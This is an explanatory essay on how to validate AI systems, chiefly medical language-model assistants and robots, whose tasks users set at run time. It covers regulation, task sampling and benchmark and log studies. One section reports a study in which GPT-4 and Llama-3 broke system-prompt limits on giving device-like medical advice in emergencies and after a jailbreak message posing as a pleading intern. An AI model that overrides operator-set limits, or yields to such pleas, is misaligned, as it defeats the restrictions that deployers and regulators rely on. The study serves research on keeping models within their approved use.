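# Validating AI systems whose task is set by the user at run time

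## What validation assumes and what changes when the user sets the task

Validation means confirming, with objective evidence, that a product does the job people need it for. Medical device manufacturers must validate what they sell, and engineers do much the same for other products that can injure someone. They normally know the job in advance. A thermometer's job is to measure temperature, so its maker can test how well it does that.

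Many AI systems now have no single job. A large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text and responds to requests in ordinary language, will attempt almost any task a user types. Some robots take instructions the same way. The user sets the task after the system is released, often in one sentence, and nobody has tested that exact task beforehand. Such a task is a *run-time task*. There is no settled view of what evidence would show that a system will handle one safely. In August 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, was still asking for public comment on how to evaluate devices built on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images on request.

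### Verification and validation

Engineers use verification to check whether a system matches its specification, and validation to check whether it serves its purpose for the people who will use it. Suppose a program calculates drug doses exactly according to the formula in its specification, but the formula is wrong for small children. The program would pass verification, but validation for a children's ward ought to catch the error.

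FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) makes the same distinction. Verification shows that the output of each development phase meets the requirements for that phase. Testing is one way to show this, along with code inspection and analysis. Validation confirms that the specifications fit user needs and intended uses, and that the software can consistently meet those specifications. The international standard ISO 9000 ties validation to a "specific intended use or application", and the US standards agency NIST adopts this definition for AI in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023). This is also the legal meaning for devices sold in the United States, because the federal device rule, eCFR's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2024), has taken its definitions from ISO standards since February 2026.

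(Machine-learning engineers often use "validation" for something else, the tuning of a model on held-back data during development. A draft guidance, FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), advises manufacturers to avoid that usage in their applications.)

Under the ISO definition, validation confirms that a product suits a specific use, so an evaluator needs a fixed purpose, a known population of inputs and a standard of success. A requirements document usually sets these out, and the FDA said in 2002 that nobody can complete software validation without one.

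### A device with one job

*Foundation models for generalist medical artificial intelligence* (Moor, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) uses software that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays as its example of conventional medical AI. Developers train this software on images that experts have labelled positive or negative for pneumonia. It can only detect pneumonia, so it cannot write a full radiology report.

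To validate the device, its manufacturer might declare that its intended use is to flag possible pneumonia on chest X-rays of adults in emergency departments, for a doctor to confirm. It would then gather X-rays not used in training, from hospitals, scanners and patients like those the device is meant for. Radiologists who cannot see the device's output would decide which images show pneumonia, and their verdict would be the reference standard. Before the test, the manufacturer would set the pass mark and work out how many images it needs. FDA recommends all of this in the 2025 draft, along with separate results for subgroups such as age, sex, hospital site and equipment brand. Where the device assists a doctor, the main evidence is usually a reader study, which compares doctors' performance with and without it.

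In a hypothetical test, the device passes if it catches at least 90% of true pneumonia cases, with 95% confidence. The test set holds 400 such cases and the device flags 374, or 93.5%. The confidence interval runs from roughly 91% to 96%, so the device passes. The interval applies to future patients because their X-rays come from the same population, the device answers the same question about them, and the same standard determines the correct answer. The inference weakens if a hospital installs an unusual scanner, and the test provides no evidence of the device's accuracy if a doctor asks about a collapsed lung instead.

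Validation has never given certainty, even for a system like the pneumonia detector. FDA conceded in 2002 that a developer cannot test forever, that testing alone is usually insufficient, and that validation is largely a matter of building a "level of confidence". But the pneumonia detector's evaluators at least know which task they need to be confident it can do. Most medical AI has been of this type. Moor and colleagues report that most of the more than 500 AI models FDA had cleared for clinical medicine by 2022 were approved for only one or two narrow tasks. Harvard Medical School's *Can Jack-Of-All-Trades AI Reshape Medicine?* describes such models as "narrow specialists".

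### What a run-time task consists of

Robotics supplies a compact definition of a task. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, a test suite that alters familiar robot tasks to see whether robots have merely memorised them, write a task as a triple:

T = (l, e, G)

Here *l* is an instruction in ordinary language, such as "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket." The environment *e* covers the visual setting, the objects in it and where they start. The success criterion *G* takes a state of the world and the instruction, and returns 1 if the state satisfies the instruction and 0 otherwise. The robot's score on the task is the probability that it reaches a state where *G* equals 1 within a set number of steps.

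The pneumonia detector's instruction (does this image show pneumonia?) and success criterion (agreement with the radiologists) never change. Only the environment varies, since each patient's image is different. Validation therefore samples environments and holds the instruction and criterion fixed.

A doctor using a hospital AI assistant that reads patient records might type, "List this patient's anticoagulant doses and flag interactions with the antibiotic I am about to prescribe." Anticoagulants slow blood clotting. Some antibiotics strengthen the effect of warfarin, a common anticoagulant, enough to cause dangerous bleeding, so a wrong answer could harm the patient.

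The developer did not know *l*. It may have foreseen questions about medication, but not this combination of a list and a warning. It knows *e* in part, because it has seen many patient records and can collect more. But the antibiotic is not in this patient's record, because the doctor has not prescribed it yet. The assistant has to find a draft order, ask, or guess.

The success criterion, *G*, is the hardest to recover. It depends on the instruction, so a developer who does not know the instruction cannot know the criterion, and the doctor has not spelled it out. "Doses" could mean what someone prescribed or what the nurses gave. It is also unclear whether the list should include the small amounts of heparin that staff use to keep a drip line open, or whether the assistant should flag every interaction in the reference book or only those that would change the prescription. A long list of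 trivial warnings could make the doctor miss an important one. Good pharmacists would settle these points from context, but they might settle them differently.

A robot operator's request has the same gaps. Someone in a laboratory tells a robot, "Put the bottles from this bench into the bin by the door." The developer has never seen this bench. One bottle is half full of solvent, and the operator probably did not mean that one. If *G* depends only on whether the bottles end up in the bin, a robot that knocks over a flask on the way still counts as a success. A safety claim therefore needs conditions on what happens along the way, and users rarely state those either.

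Requests that share a goal and a standard of success belong to one *task kind*, such as "summarise the drug history". A *case* is one instance of a task kind, such as one patient's record or one bench. The *task space* is all the task kinds that users could ask for. Conventional validation tests many cases of one task kind. For the hospital assistant, there is also uncertainty across task kinds, and nobody has a list of them.

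### How the problem looked from medicine

Moor and colleagues described this difficulty in *Nature* in April 2023, before the systems they had in mind existed. They predicted "generalist medical AI", models that would take in any combination of images, records, laboratory results and speech, and learn a new task from a plain description of it. They called that ability dynamic task specification. In one of their examples, a user asks how thick the gallbladder wall is on an ultrasound, in millimetres. In another, a doctor supplies the histories of ten patients with a newly emerging viral infection and asks how likely the current patient is to have it too.

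In the virus request, the doctor teaches the model about a disease while asking about it, so the system that responds behaves differently from the one the developer tested, even though no code has changed. Under the 2002 principles, a manufacturer that changes its software, even slightly, must re-establish that the software is valid, but it is not clear that a prompt would trigger that duty.

Moor and colleagues contrast a model that diagnoses one type of cancer from a brain scan with one that a user may ask to diagnose any disease from the scan. The general model can face tasks "set forth by an end user for the first time", which makes it "categorically more challenging" to anticipate how it will fail. They add that its answers are harder to check. A single radiologist or pathologist can confirm a cancer classification, but an answer that combines a diagnosis, a treatment recommendation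 and a literature review may need a panel of specialists. So it can be unclear what counts as success even after the system has answered.

They put responsibility on developers and regulators to explain how they tested a model and which uses they approved. They also propose that the interface show "off-label usage" warnings when a request enters unfamiliar territory, instead of confidently inventing an answer. (Doctors use a drug off-label when they prescribe it for a purpose the regulator has not approved.) This is sensible, but it assumes that the approved uses are clearly defined and that software can detect when a request falls outside them. Suppose the hospital assistant is approved to summarise medication records, and the doctor asks it in one sentence to list the anticoagulant doses and flag an interaction with a drug that is not yet in the record. Listing the doses is plainly within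 the approval, but flagging the interaction probably is not.

The regulatory question has largely yet to arise. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the US market uses generative AI in a regulated way.

### Why evaluators lose their target

Legal and computing scholars have reached a similar conclusion about regulation. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue that audits and impact assessments were developed for task-specific AI and depend on its features. When developers train a model for one objective, evaluators clearly need to measure how well it meets that objective. They can cover the intended uses because they know what inputs the system will receive. Different evaluators with the same data and metrics should also get the same result.

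A general-purpose model has none of this. Its developers trained it mainly to predict missing text, and nobody uses it for that. Evaluators therefore measure broad capabilities such as reasoning, usually with multiple-choice or yes/no questions, and hope that the scores predict performance on specific real tasks. Wang and colleagues call this link "often quite tenuous". Results also shift with the wording of prompts and with later training, so a test of a few set-ups is a poor guide to others. Wang and colleagues also see a "framing trap" in evaluating a model in isolation, because harm arises from the model together with the people and institution around it.

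Their remedy is to regulate applications instead of models. This solves part of the problem for the hospital assistant, because evaluators would know the hospital, the record system and the staff's training, and could test the assistant in that setting. They would still not know what a doctor will ask it to do. Naming the application narrows the range of possible tasks but does not fix the task unless the application is very narrow.

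Regulators addressed general-purpose software long before language models. FDA noted in 2002 that off-the-shelf programs may have many capabilities, only a few of which a device manufacturer needs, and made the manufacturer responsible for showing that the program works in its chosen application. This meant that whoever chose the use had to validate it. When the task is set at run time, the person choosing the use is a doctor in the middle of a shift, who has perhaps a minute to spare and no test set.

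Regulators acknowledge the gap. The draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), lists misaligned performance "if context-of-use differs from validation" among the risks, and notes that generative AI may need considerations beyond those it covers. FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, as quoted by Digital Health Insights, says that methods for "software with bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit generative devices.

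### Why high average accuracy does not settle it

A developer might reply that its assistant answers 97% of test requests correctly and does better than most alternatives. The doctor could learn little from this figure even if it is accurate.

A high average accuracy can hide poor performance on a less common kind of task. Imagine that 95% of requests are for summaries and letters, which the assistant gets right 99% of the time, and 5% are for drug interaction checks, which it gets right 60% of the time. Its average accuracy is 97%, but a doctor who asks whether an antibiotic interacts with another drug has a 40% chance of getting a wrong answer. FDA similarly warns that good results in some patient subgroups can mask poor results in others. An evaluator can list the patient subgroups that matter and report on each, but when users set the task at run time, the list of task kinds is incomplete.

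A worse difficulty is that users may make kinds of request that the test set did not contain. Suppose these are one request in ten, and call this proportion the *unseen share*. The assistant's success rate on them could be anywhere from zero to 100%, because the test did not measure it. If the assistant scores 97% on the kinds in the test set, its success rate over all requests could therefore be anywhere from 87% to 97%. Testing more cases of the familiar kinds would make the 97% more precise but leave this range almost as wide. Only an argument that performance carries over from one kind of task to another can narrow it.

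Accuracy also counts all errors alike, so a clumsy sentence in a discharge letter counts as much as a missed bleeding risk. NIST points out that some failures do greater harm than others, and asks developers to pair every accuracy figure with a test set representative of expected use. Building such a test set for a system whose task is set by the user requires knowing the *operational profile*, or how often each kind of task occurs in practice. Nobody knows this profile before release, and it changes afterward as users discover what else they can ask for.

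### The kinds of evidence on offer

Developers and regulators have several ways to proceed. A manufacturer can declare an intended use and restrict the system to it, which shrinks the task space, ideally enough for ordinary validation to work again. In *task sampling*, evaluators test some kinds of task from the task space and infer performance on the rest. A developer can publish a *capability envelope*, a stated set of conditions and difficulty levels within which it claims the system performs to a given standard. *Competency assessment* uses examinations and supervised practice instead of testing one declared function. FDA put it forward in its August 2026 paper, with the training of physicians as a model. *Runtime checks* test each request, action or output while the system is in use, and can lead to *abstention*, where the system declines to act or hands the task to a person. A *safety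 argument* sets out how such evidence supports a claim of safety and which assumptions the claim needs.

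## Limiting the tasks through a declared intended use

A manufacturer can make an open-ended system testable by declaring what it is for. The declaration names a purpose and usually the patients, users and setting. The manufacturer gathers evidence for that purpose, the regulator judges the product against it, and the label binds the manufacturer to it. This suits the pneumonia detector because nobody can ask it to do anything else. But a hospital assistant with a text box will attempt tasks outside its declared purpose as readily as those inside it, because the declaration alone limits only what the manufacturer may claim, not what the software does.

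### Intended use and off-label use in the United States

US law treats software as a medical device if someone intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, with some exceptions. Under the federal rule, eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses*, the intended use depends on the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the labelling. The manufacturer's statements are evidence of that intent. FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for the agency's outside advisers, also lists the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution as evidence, so a disclaimer does not necessarily determine whether software is a medical device.

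Martin and Peile (2026) argue that the intended use of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service for consumers, includes diagnosis from symptoms and that FDA should step in. Disclaimers have also become rare. EMARKETER describes a study in which about 26% of answers to medical questions from AI models released in 2022 carried a warning, compared with 1% of answers from models released in 2025.

The declared use also determines how a device reaches the market. Most low- and moderate-risk devices that need FDA review go through a 510(k) submission, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The two devices must have the same intended use, so a manufacturer that declares a new and very broad use has no older device to compare with and must take a more demanding route.

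Under U.S. Code's *Practice of medicine* (2024), clinicians may use a legally marketed device off-label, since FDA's governing statute does not restrict a practitioner's authority to use it on a patient "for any condition or disease". The manufacturer may not promote off-label uses, because the section's last sentence keeps the existing ban (FindLaw, *Practice of medicine*). But under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), an off-label use does not become an intended use merely because the manufacturer knows about it.

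These rules work tolerably well when a professional chooses off-label use deliberately. A doctor who uses a catheter in a vessel that the label doesn't mention knows the use is off-label, can read what colleagues have published, and watches what happens. But a doctor who asks the hospital assistant about anticoagulants and an antibiotic may not know which uses are approved. Even if the manufacturer learned from its logs that a third of all requests fell outside the label, that knowledge alone would not oblige it to declare those uses and gather evidence for them.

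### Intended purpose in Europe

Under the EU Medical Device Regulation, a device's "intended purpose" is determined from the manufacturer's label, instructions, advertising and clinical evaluation. Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt, in *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine*, describe how risk management follows from that purpose. The manufacturer defines the intended use and any misuse it can reasonably foresee. It then estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be, and adds safeguards until the remaining risk is acceptable. After release, it monitors the device, including off-label use, and investigates whether the risks are still acceptable when such use occurs.

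*New regulatory thinking is needed for AI-based personalised drug and cell therapies* notes that the EU classes software that suggests diagnoses or treatments to clinicians as at least a moderate-risk device, while the US exempts some of it from device regulation.

The EU AI Act adds separate obligations for general-purpose models, which it defines partly by their "significant generality" (quoted in Wang and colleagues). Its strictest rules, for high-risk systems, depend largely on a system's intended purpose. Under Article 25, anyone who changes the purpose of a system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk takes on the legal duties of its provider. This rule makes sense for a hospital that decides to use an ordinary chatbot to sort emergency patients, because the hospital makes one identifiable decision and has time to test the system. Treating a single typed request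 as a change of purpose makes much less sense, because a doctor who typed one would have to give the authorities technical documentation before reading the answer.

### General claims and specific claims

Regulators dealt with flexible products long before AI. A scalpel cuts many tissues, and an ultrasound machine can image most soft parts of the body. Manufacturers got such devices cleared for a general use and later wanted to advertise a specific one. FDA's *General/Specific Intended Use* (1998) explains how the agency decides whether the specific use falls within the general one.

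The guidance ranks claims by how specific they are. For a diagnostic device, the most general claim is that it measures something or produces an image. More specific claims name a group of patients or a part of the body, then a clinical use such as screening, and finally an effect on patients' health. For a treatment device the ranking runs from a function, such as cutting, through tissue, organ and disease to the outcome. FDA then weighs seven factors:

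- whether the specific use brings new risks
- how far it affects public health
- how much evidence already exists
- whether the same measures of success still apply
- whether the device is a tool in the doctor's hands or is itself the treatment
- whether it now needs another product alongside it
- whether design changes have made it less suitable for its other uses

FDA declined to turn these into a fixed rule, but gave past decisions as examples.

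| Device | General use | Specific use | FDA's decision and a main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound | Evaluate soft tissue | Distinguish tendons and nerves | Within the general use: no significant added risk |
| Ultrasound | Evaluate soft tissue | Help tell benign from malignant breast lesions | New use: a missed cancer could delay a biopsy |
| Antibody test for *H. pylori* | Patients with ulcers | Children with ulcers | Within the general use: ample evidence across ages |
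| Factor VII clotting test | Patients with a known or suspected deficiency | Predict stroke in adults without symptoms | New use: results could lead to invasive tests, and published evidence was thin |
| Radiofrequency device | Destroy soft tissue in urology | Treat prostate cancer | New use: success now means the patient's health, not destroyed tissue |

The two ultrasound cases involve the same machine but differ in the decision that depends on the image. Requests to the hospital assistant can differ in the same way. A user might ask what the radiologist wrote about a breast lesion, which calls for information from the record, and then ask whether the patient needs a biopsy, which calls for a decision about cancer. An ultrasound manufacturer that wanted to claim the more specific use had to give FDA new evidence, but the assistant's user can move from the general use to the specific one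 by typing another sentence, without anyone submitting evidence.

The factors also help explain why a general claim is acceptable for a scalpel. Cutting has much the same measure of success in most tissues, and the surgeon performs the rest of the task. The claim that an AI system "answers questions about patient records" has no common measure of success, because each kind of question needs its own.

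### Clearing a broad model for named indications

A manufacturer can also build a broad model and seek clearance for one narrow use at a time. In 2025, for example, the FDA cleared software from the radiology company Aidoc for flagging rib fractures on CT scans. The software runs on a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, but the clearance covers only rib fractures.

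In its 2024 briefing, FDA gives the example of a model that recognises tumour tissue on biopsy images and might work on several types of tissue. Its manufacturer could collect evidence for lung tissue first, then breast, then colon, and add each to the label. Each new indication takes less work to build because the model is shared, but evaluators still need cases to test it on. If every indication needed 400 positive cases, as the pneumonia detector did, 20 indications would need 8,000, and for a rare cancer the manufacturer might wait years to find enough.

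A list of permitted tasks gives good evidence when the interface offers only those tasks. Free text weakens that evidence because users can request unlisted tasks, and the system can produce unlisted output even when the requested task is on the list. Two of FDA's examples illustrate the second problem. In one, FDA imagines an app that tells users whether a herb and a drug are known to interact. A generative version might also recommend a different combination, which is treatment advice. In the other, software summarises a conversation between doctor and patient and inserts a diagnosis that neither of them mentioned.

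### Qualifying a platform and validating each use

Regulated laboratories have another way of handling flexible software such as spreadsheets. Users can write their own formulas, so no vendor can validate every calculation its customers will build. The laboratory therefore first checks that the spreadsheet program is correctly installed and controls its version, which engineers call qualification. It then validates each worksheet separately.

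Suppose an analyst builds a worksheet that converts an instrument reading into a drug concentration. The analyst writes down what it should calculate, enters readings with known answers, compares the results with a hand calculation and locks the formula cells. Staff use the worksheet on real samples only after a colleague has reviewed the work, and a changed formula has to go through the tests again.

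Like a new worksheet, a typed request determines what the software will do. But the assistant carries it out as soon as the doctor presses enter, before anyone can write down the correct result, try known cases or review the wording. The doctor may never use the same wording again, so testing it afterward would help very few people.

Qualifying the platform also provides less assurance for a language model than for a spreadsheet program. A multiplication sign means the same thing in every worksheet, so a check on the spreadsheet program carries over to formulas nobody has written yet. A language model has to interpret each request, and a test of how it interpreted one is weak evidence of how it will interpret the next. FDA warns that a manufacturer building on another company's foundation model may know little about the model's training data, and that a change to the model could alter what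 the device does.

A hospital could define tasks before use by saving requests. Its pharmacists might write "List this patient's anticoagulant doses", define which doses count, test the request on a few hundred records and assign it to a button. The test would provide sound evidence about how well the button works, but doctors would still want the text box so they could type their own requests.

### Decision support that escapes device rules

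Some clinical software falls outside device regulation altogether, so its developer never has to show FDA any evidence. Congress set four conditions for this, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on January 29, explains how the agency reads them:

1. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
2. It must work from medical information, such as records and clinical guidelines.
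3. It must support a health professional's decision without directing it.
4. It must let the professional check the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not have to rely on it.

FDA loosened the third condition in 2026. As FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) explains, the 2022 version treated software as a device if it gave one specific answer instead of a list of options. FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Responds to FDA Request for Input* (2026) asks the agency to make this permanent. FDA also removed time-critical decisions from the third condition, as the National Law Review notes. Software for these decisions still fails the fourth condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to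 check its reasoning.

A doctor using the hospital assistant could move between these regulatory categories several times in one conversation. FDA lists warnings about drug interactions among its examples of exempt functions. If the doctor asks which antibiotic to prescribe, given the patient's symptoms and earlier antibiotics, the assistant may give a single recommendation, and FDA would probably not intervene. If the patient may have sepsis and needs treatment within minutes, the same question is time-critical and requires a regulated device. A question about an attached chest X-ray also requires one.

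The guidance classifies each software function by what its manufacturer intends, and it does not mention generative AI. It suits a program with separate functions for interaction warnings and treatment options. An assistant with one text box has no separate functions, so its manufacturer would have to restrict the model itself to the permitted kinds of answer.

### Whether instructions keep a model within its role

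Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested whether written instructions could limit a model to a declared use in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*. They used 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3. They told each model that it was a decision support tool in a doctor's office and was not authorised by the FDA as a device. They also told it that it could support a professional's judgment but not replace it, and that giving a specific diagnosis, treatment or directive would break the rules, especially in an emergency.

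Each model then received three requests in turn. The first asked for advice on preventive care for a hypothetical patient. The second described an emergency. The third was a jailbreak, a message meant to make a model ignore its rules, in which the user pleaded for help as an intern who did not know what to do. Weissman and colleagues wrote scenarios for five specialties, with cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis, stroke and opioid overdose as the emergencies, and ran each scenario five times, which gave 25 responses per model to each request. They also repeated the experiment with 48 examples of permitted and forbidden advice, taken word for word from FDA's 2022 guidance.

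On preventive care, every final answer stayed within the rules, although Llama-3 sometimes began a forbidden answer and then replaced it with a refusal. In the emergencies, GPT-4 gave device-like advice in 100% of its responses and Llama-3 in 52%, and the 48 examples did not change the overall rates. After the intern's plea, the examples lowered GPT-4's rate from 80% to 68% but raised Llama-3's from 36% to 76%. That rise may be partly due to chance, because each figure is based on only five scenarios. GPT-4's emergency result is harder to dismiss, because it broke the rules every time without any trick.

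All of the advice was clinically appropriate. For the overdose, GPT-4 recommended calling emergency services and giving naloxone, which reverses the effect of opioids. A model that followed its instructions would have withheld that advice, so keeping to a declared use can conflict with safety in an emergency. Some of the other advice, such as giving intravenous antibiotics, was suitable only for a trained clinician, so its safety depended on who was asking.

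These models are now old, so their rates are not reliable estimates for current ones. Weissman and colleagues also tested only prompts, whereas a developer could retrain the model or add separate software that blocks requests outside its scope. FDA has since replaced the guidance that supplied the rules. Under the new guidance, some single recommendations would probably no longer count as device output, but advice on time-critical emergencies still would.

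### Reasoning backward from users and uses

Onitiu and colleagues think the problem starts earlier, when a manufacturer declares an intended use before it understands what people will do with the model. They imagine a language model that helps general practitioners decide whom to refer for suspected lung cancer. The doctors upload records and chest X-rays and type their questions. The declared use covers patients aged 40 to 85 with common symptoms and excludes emergencies. One doctor asks for a report on signs of lung cancer. Another asks the model to rule out a lung abscess, which requires it to distinguish between lung diseases, a task the manufacturer never declared.

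Risk estimates also become unreliable when the user sets the task at run time. If the model invents a symptom that is not in the patient's notes, the manufacturer cannot easily estimate how likely this is to cause harm, because that depends on what the doctor asked. The manufacturer could treat every invented detail as a worst case, which might make the whole system look unacceptable, or rate such details as minor and miss a real danger. Human feedback during training can penalise obvious falsehoods, but it is less helpful with a plausible symptom that this particular patient does not have.

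Onitiu and colleagues propose that manufacturers "walk backward" as a supplement to the EU's existing process. The manufacturer first explores what the model can do, who might use it and what they might ask. It works out which kinds of question the model can answer, how users need to phrase them and which clinical needs the answers meet. It then assesses the hazards of each use and how far safeguards reduce them. It settles the intended use only after these steps, and revises it as monitoring reveals new uses.

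This is a better way to write a declaration, and it would probably have uncovered the question about the abscess before release. But the case for it rests on an imagined device, so it does not show how many unexpected requests the method would catch. The method also still produces a set of named tasks. Exploration can reduce the share of requests that nobody foresees, but developers can only test those that occur to them or to the people they consult.

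Users object that a short list of approved questions removes much of the reason for having a general model. *Bridging the gap*, a guide to introducing language models in healthcare, compares them to a Swiss army knife because one tool can handle both paperwork and clinical decisions. If the hospital's assistant accepts only a dozen questions, a doctor with a different question may turn to a phone chatbot that has no declared medical use.

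Weissman and colleagues call for new methods that keep a model within its approved indication without making its answers rigid. They also suggest that regulators might authorise "generalized" decision support that is not tied to specific indications, or even approve the firm instead of each device. They concede that nobody yet knows the best way to assess the safety and effectiveness of a system with such a broad purpose. In August 2026, FDA proposed one possible approach, which borrows from the training of physicians.

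## Testing on a sample of tasks

Medical examiners set a few hundred questions and infer from the answers how a student would handle diseases the exam didn't cover. Evaluators can likewise test an AI system on some kinds of request and infer how it would handle others. The inference can be no better than their choice of tasks and their ability to tell a good answer from a bad one.

### The procedure

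For the hospital assistant, the procedure has six steps:

1. Define the task space by listing the kinds of request doctors could make, such as "summarise the drug history" or "check a new drug for interactions".
2. Estimate the operational profile, or how often each kind occurs.
3. Draw task kinds at random from the list.
4. Draw cases within each kind, such as 30 patients' records.
5. Run the assistant on every case and score its answers.
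6. Infer how often it will fail on future requests.

Statisticians call steps 3 and 4 two-stage sampling. Polling firms use it when they pick towns at random and then households within each town. The pneumonia detector had only one kind of task, so there was no need to sample kinds.

The random draw in step 3 justifies the inference in step 6. If evaluators instead pick the kinds of task that are easy to test, perhaps because a data set already exists, they can still calculate a failure rate, but it describes only those kinds. A draw that gives every kind an equal chance estimates the average failure rate across kinds. To estimate the failure rate across requests, which is usually what a hospital wants to know, evaluators can make each kind's chance proportional to how often users request it.

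Nobody has a complete list of tasks to sample from. Evaluators have built partial lists by asking experts, reading logs of real use, and letting testers make up their own tasks.

### Tasks that experts list

Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *MedHELM*, worked with clinicians to list the tasks a medical language model might have to do. They and one clinician first sorted tasks named in a review of earlier studies into a list of 98. Then 29 clinicians from 14 specialties rated the list 4.21 out of 5 for comprehensiveness and wrote 107 comments, and the list grew to 121 tasks in 22 subcategories. The tasks fall under five headings: clinical decision support, note generation, patient communication, research assistance and administration.

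Bedi and colleagues then assembled 35 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases with a scoring rule. Each of the 22 subcategories has at least one benchmark, but 15 have only one, and at least 86 of the 121 tasks have no benchmark of their own. For example, the task "Check drug interactions" is in the subcategory "Planning Treatments", which also includes predicting how a patient will respond to treatment. A good score for that subcategory therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone tested drug interactions.

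Nine models from 2024 and early 2025 were scored on a scale from 0 to 1. They scored 0.74 to 0.85 for writing notes and 0.76 to 0.89 for communicating with patients, but only 0.61 to 0.76 for decision support and 0.53 to 0.63 for administration. Newer models would score differently, but a hospital that bought one of these for its billing office based on its overall average would have discovered only in use that it was weaker at administrative work.

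An expert list can include tasks, even rare and dangerous ones, before anyone has used the system. But experts list what they consider medical work, and users may do something else. Black, Haberkorn and colleagues (2026), in *Uses of generative AI by non-clinician staff at an academic medical center*, analysed 30,503 chat threads from Stanford's children's hospital, where 98% of users with a known role were not clinicians. *MedHELM* had no tasks for five categories that together made up about 77% of use: writing emails and documents (the largest, at 53.9%), text manipulation, brainstorming, technical support and coding.

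Medical questions made up 5.9% of use. One user described a patient on three anti-seizure drugs who had constipation and abdominal pain, and asked for the possible diagnoses. An evaluator who tested only the most common uses, such as emails, would have missed this kind of question.

### Tasks that users have already asked for

Stanford's hospital for adults has its own assistant, ChatEHR, which loads a patient's record into a language model so that staff can ask about it. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of using it. Seven "automations" apply a fixed prompt to many patients, for example to find those who may be suitable for hospice care. For a new automation, the hospital builds a test set with answers that clinicians have checked. Staff can also type anything into a chat window. Shah and colleagues argue that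 no set of benchmarks can anticipate all the uses of the chat window before release, so they study the logs instead.

Between September 9 and December 1, 2025, staff held 16,427 conversations and received 23,633 responses. To identify the tasks, Shah and colleagues had a language model rewrite each query as a short description, such as "Generate discharge summaries". Software grouped the descriptions into 1,000 clusters by meaning, then merged similar clusters, which left 849. Summaries made up 30.3% of queries, and record review, such as asking about recent chemotherapy, made up 27.6%. Only 10 of the 20 most common tasks matched an entry in *MedHELM*.

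The logs also contain cases to score, but Shah and colleagues scored some kinds much more thoroughly than others. They found an average of 2.33 unsupported claims per summary in a sample of 719. Of these, 0.73 had no basis in the record and 1.60 contradicted it. For other kinds of request, the main measure of quality was the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Clinicians can't report errors they don't notice, and only about 5% of users gave feedback.

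One hospital's logs may be a poor guide to the tasks at another. Diagnostic radiology and infectious diseases were the heaviest users of ChatEHR, and a small rural hospital might have neither department. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* (Bielick, Awwad and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluation should start from the setting where a system will be used, but acknowledges that this favours rich institutions. Of 2,425 US hospitals that used predictive models, only 61% checked accuracy on their own patients, and the hospitals serving the most vulnerable people were among the least likely to do so.

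### Tasks that evaluators choose for themselves

Robot tests are slower because someone has to arrange physical objects before every attempt. Laboratories usually choose a few tasks and try to reset the scene exactly each time. In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) instead let evaluators at seven institutions test robots on any tasks they liked.

All the evaluators used the same model of robot arm. They compared seven "policies", the learned programs that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. For each comparison, a server assigned two policies at random without revealing which they were. The evaluator arranged a scene, typed an instruction, ran one policy, restored the scene and ran the other. The evaluator then scored each policy's progress from 0 to 100, stated which they preferred and explained why. The evaluators made 612 comparisons.

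A standard way to turn comparisons into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference in their abilities. It works less well when the tasks vary. If a task is so easy that both policies succeed, or so hard that both fail, the preference carries little information. Atreya and colleagues therefore added the difficulty of the task:

P(A beats B) = Σₜ νₜ · σ(θ_A + ψ_At − τₜ) · [1 − σ(θ_B + ψ_Bt − τₜ)]

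The sum runs over groups of similar tasks. Group *t* contains a share νₜ of the comparisons and has difficulty τₜ. Each policy has a general ability θ and a particular strength or weakness ψ in that group. The function σ converts any number into a probability, so each term is the chance that A succeeds on a task from the group while B fails. An algorithm estimates all these quantities from the preferences, so nobody has to sort the tasks by hand.

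To check the ranking, evaluators also ran the other five policies on every task, for 4,284 runs in total, and ranked all seven by average progress. The ranking from the paired comparisons agreed with this full ranking better than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 runs per policy did, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good match. This check somewhat favours *RoboArena*, because the full ranking came from the same tasks as the paired comparisons. But it suggests that 17 tasks poorly represent the hundreds of instructions that evaluators typed.

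Evaluators who choose their own tasks will try things that no committee would list. Their choices still aren't an operational profile, since robotics researchers presumably ask for different things than warehouse staff do. A ranking also shows which of two robots is better, but not whether either is safe. A trained operator tried each new policy before other evaluators ran it, and was ready to intervene if it was about to damage the robot.

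### Scoring answers without an answer key

Evaluators can score a multiple-choice answer against a key, but many requests have several good answers or no written reference answer. Of the 35 benchmarks in *MedHELM*, 13 require free-text responses. For these, Bedi and colleagues had three language models grade each response for accuracy, completeness and clarity, then averaged the scores.

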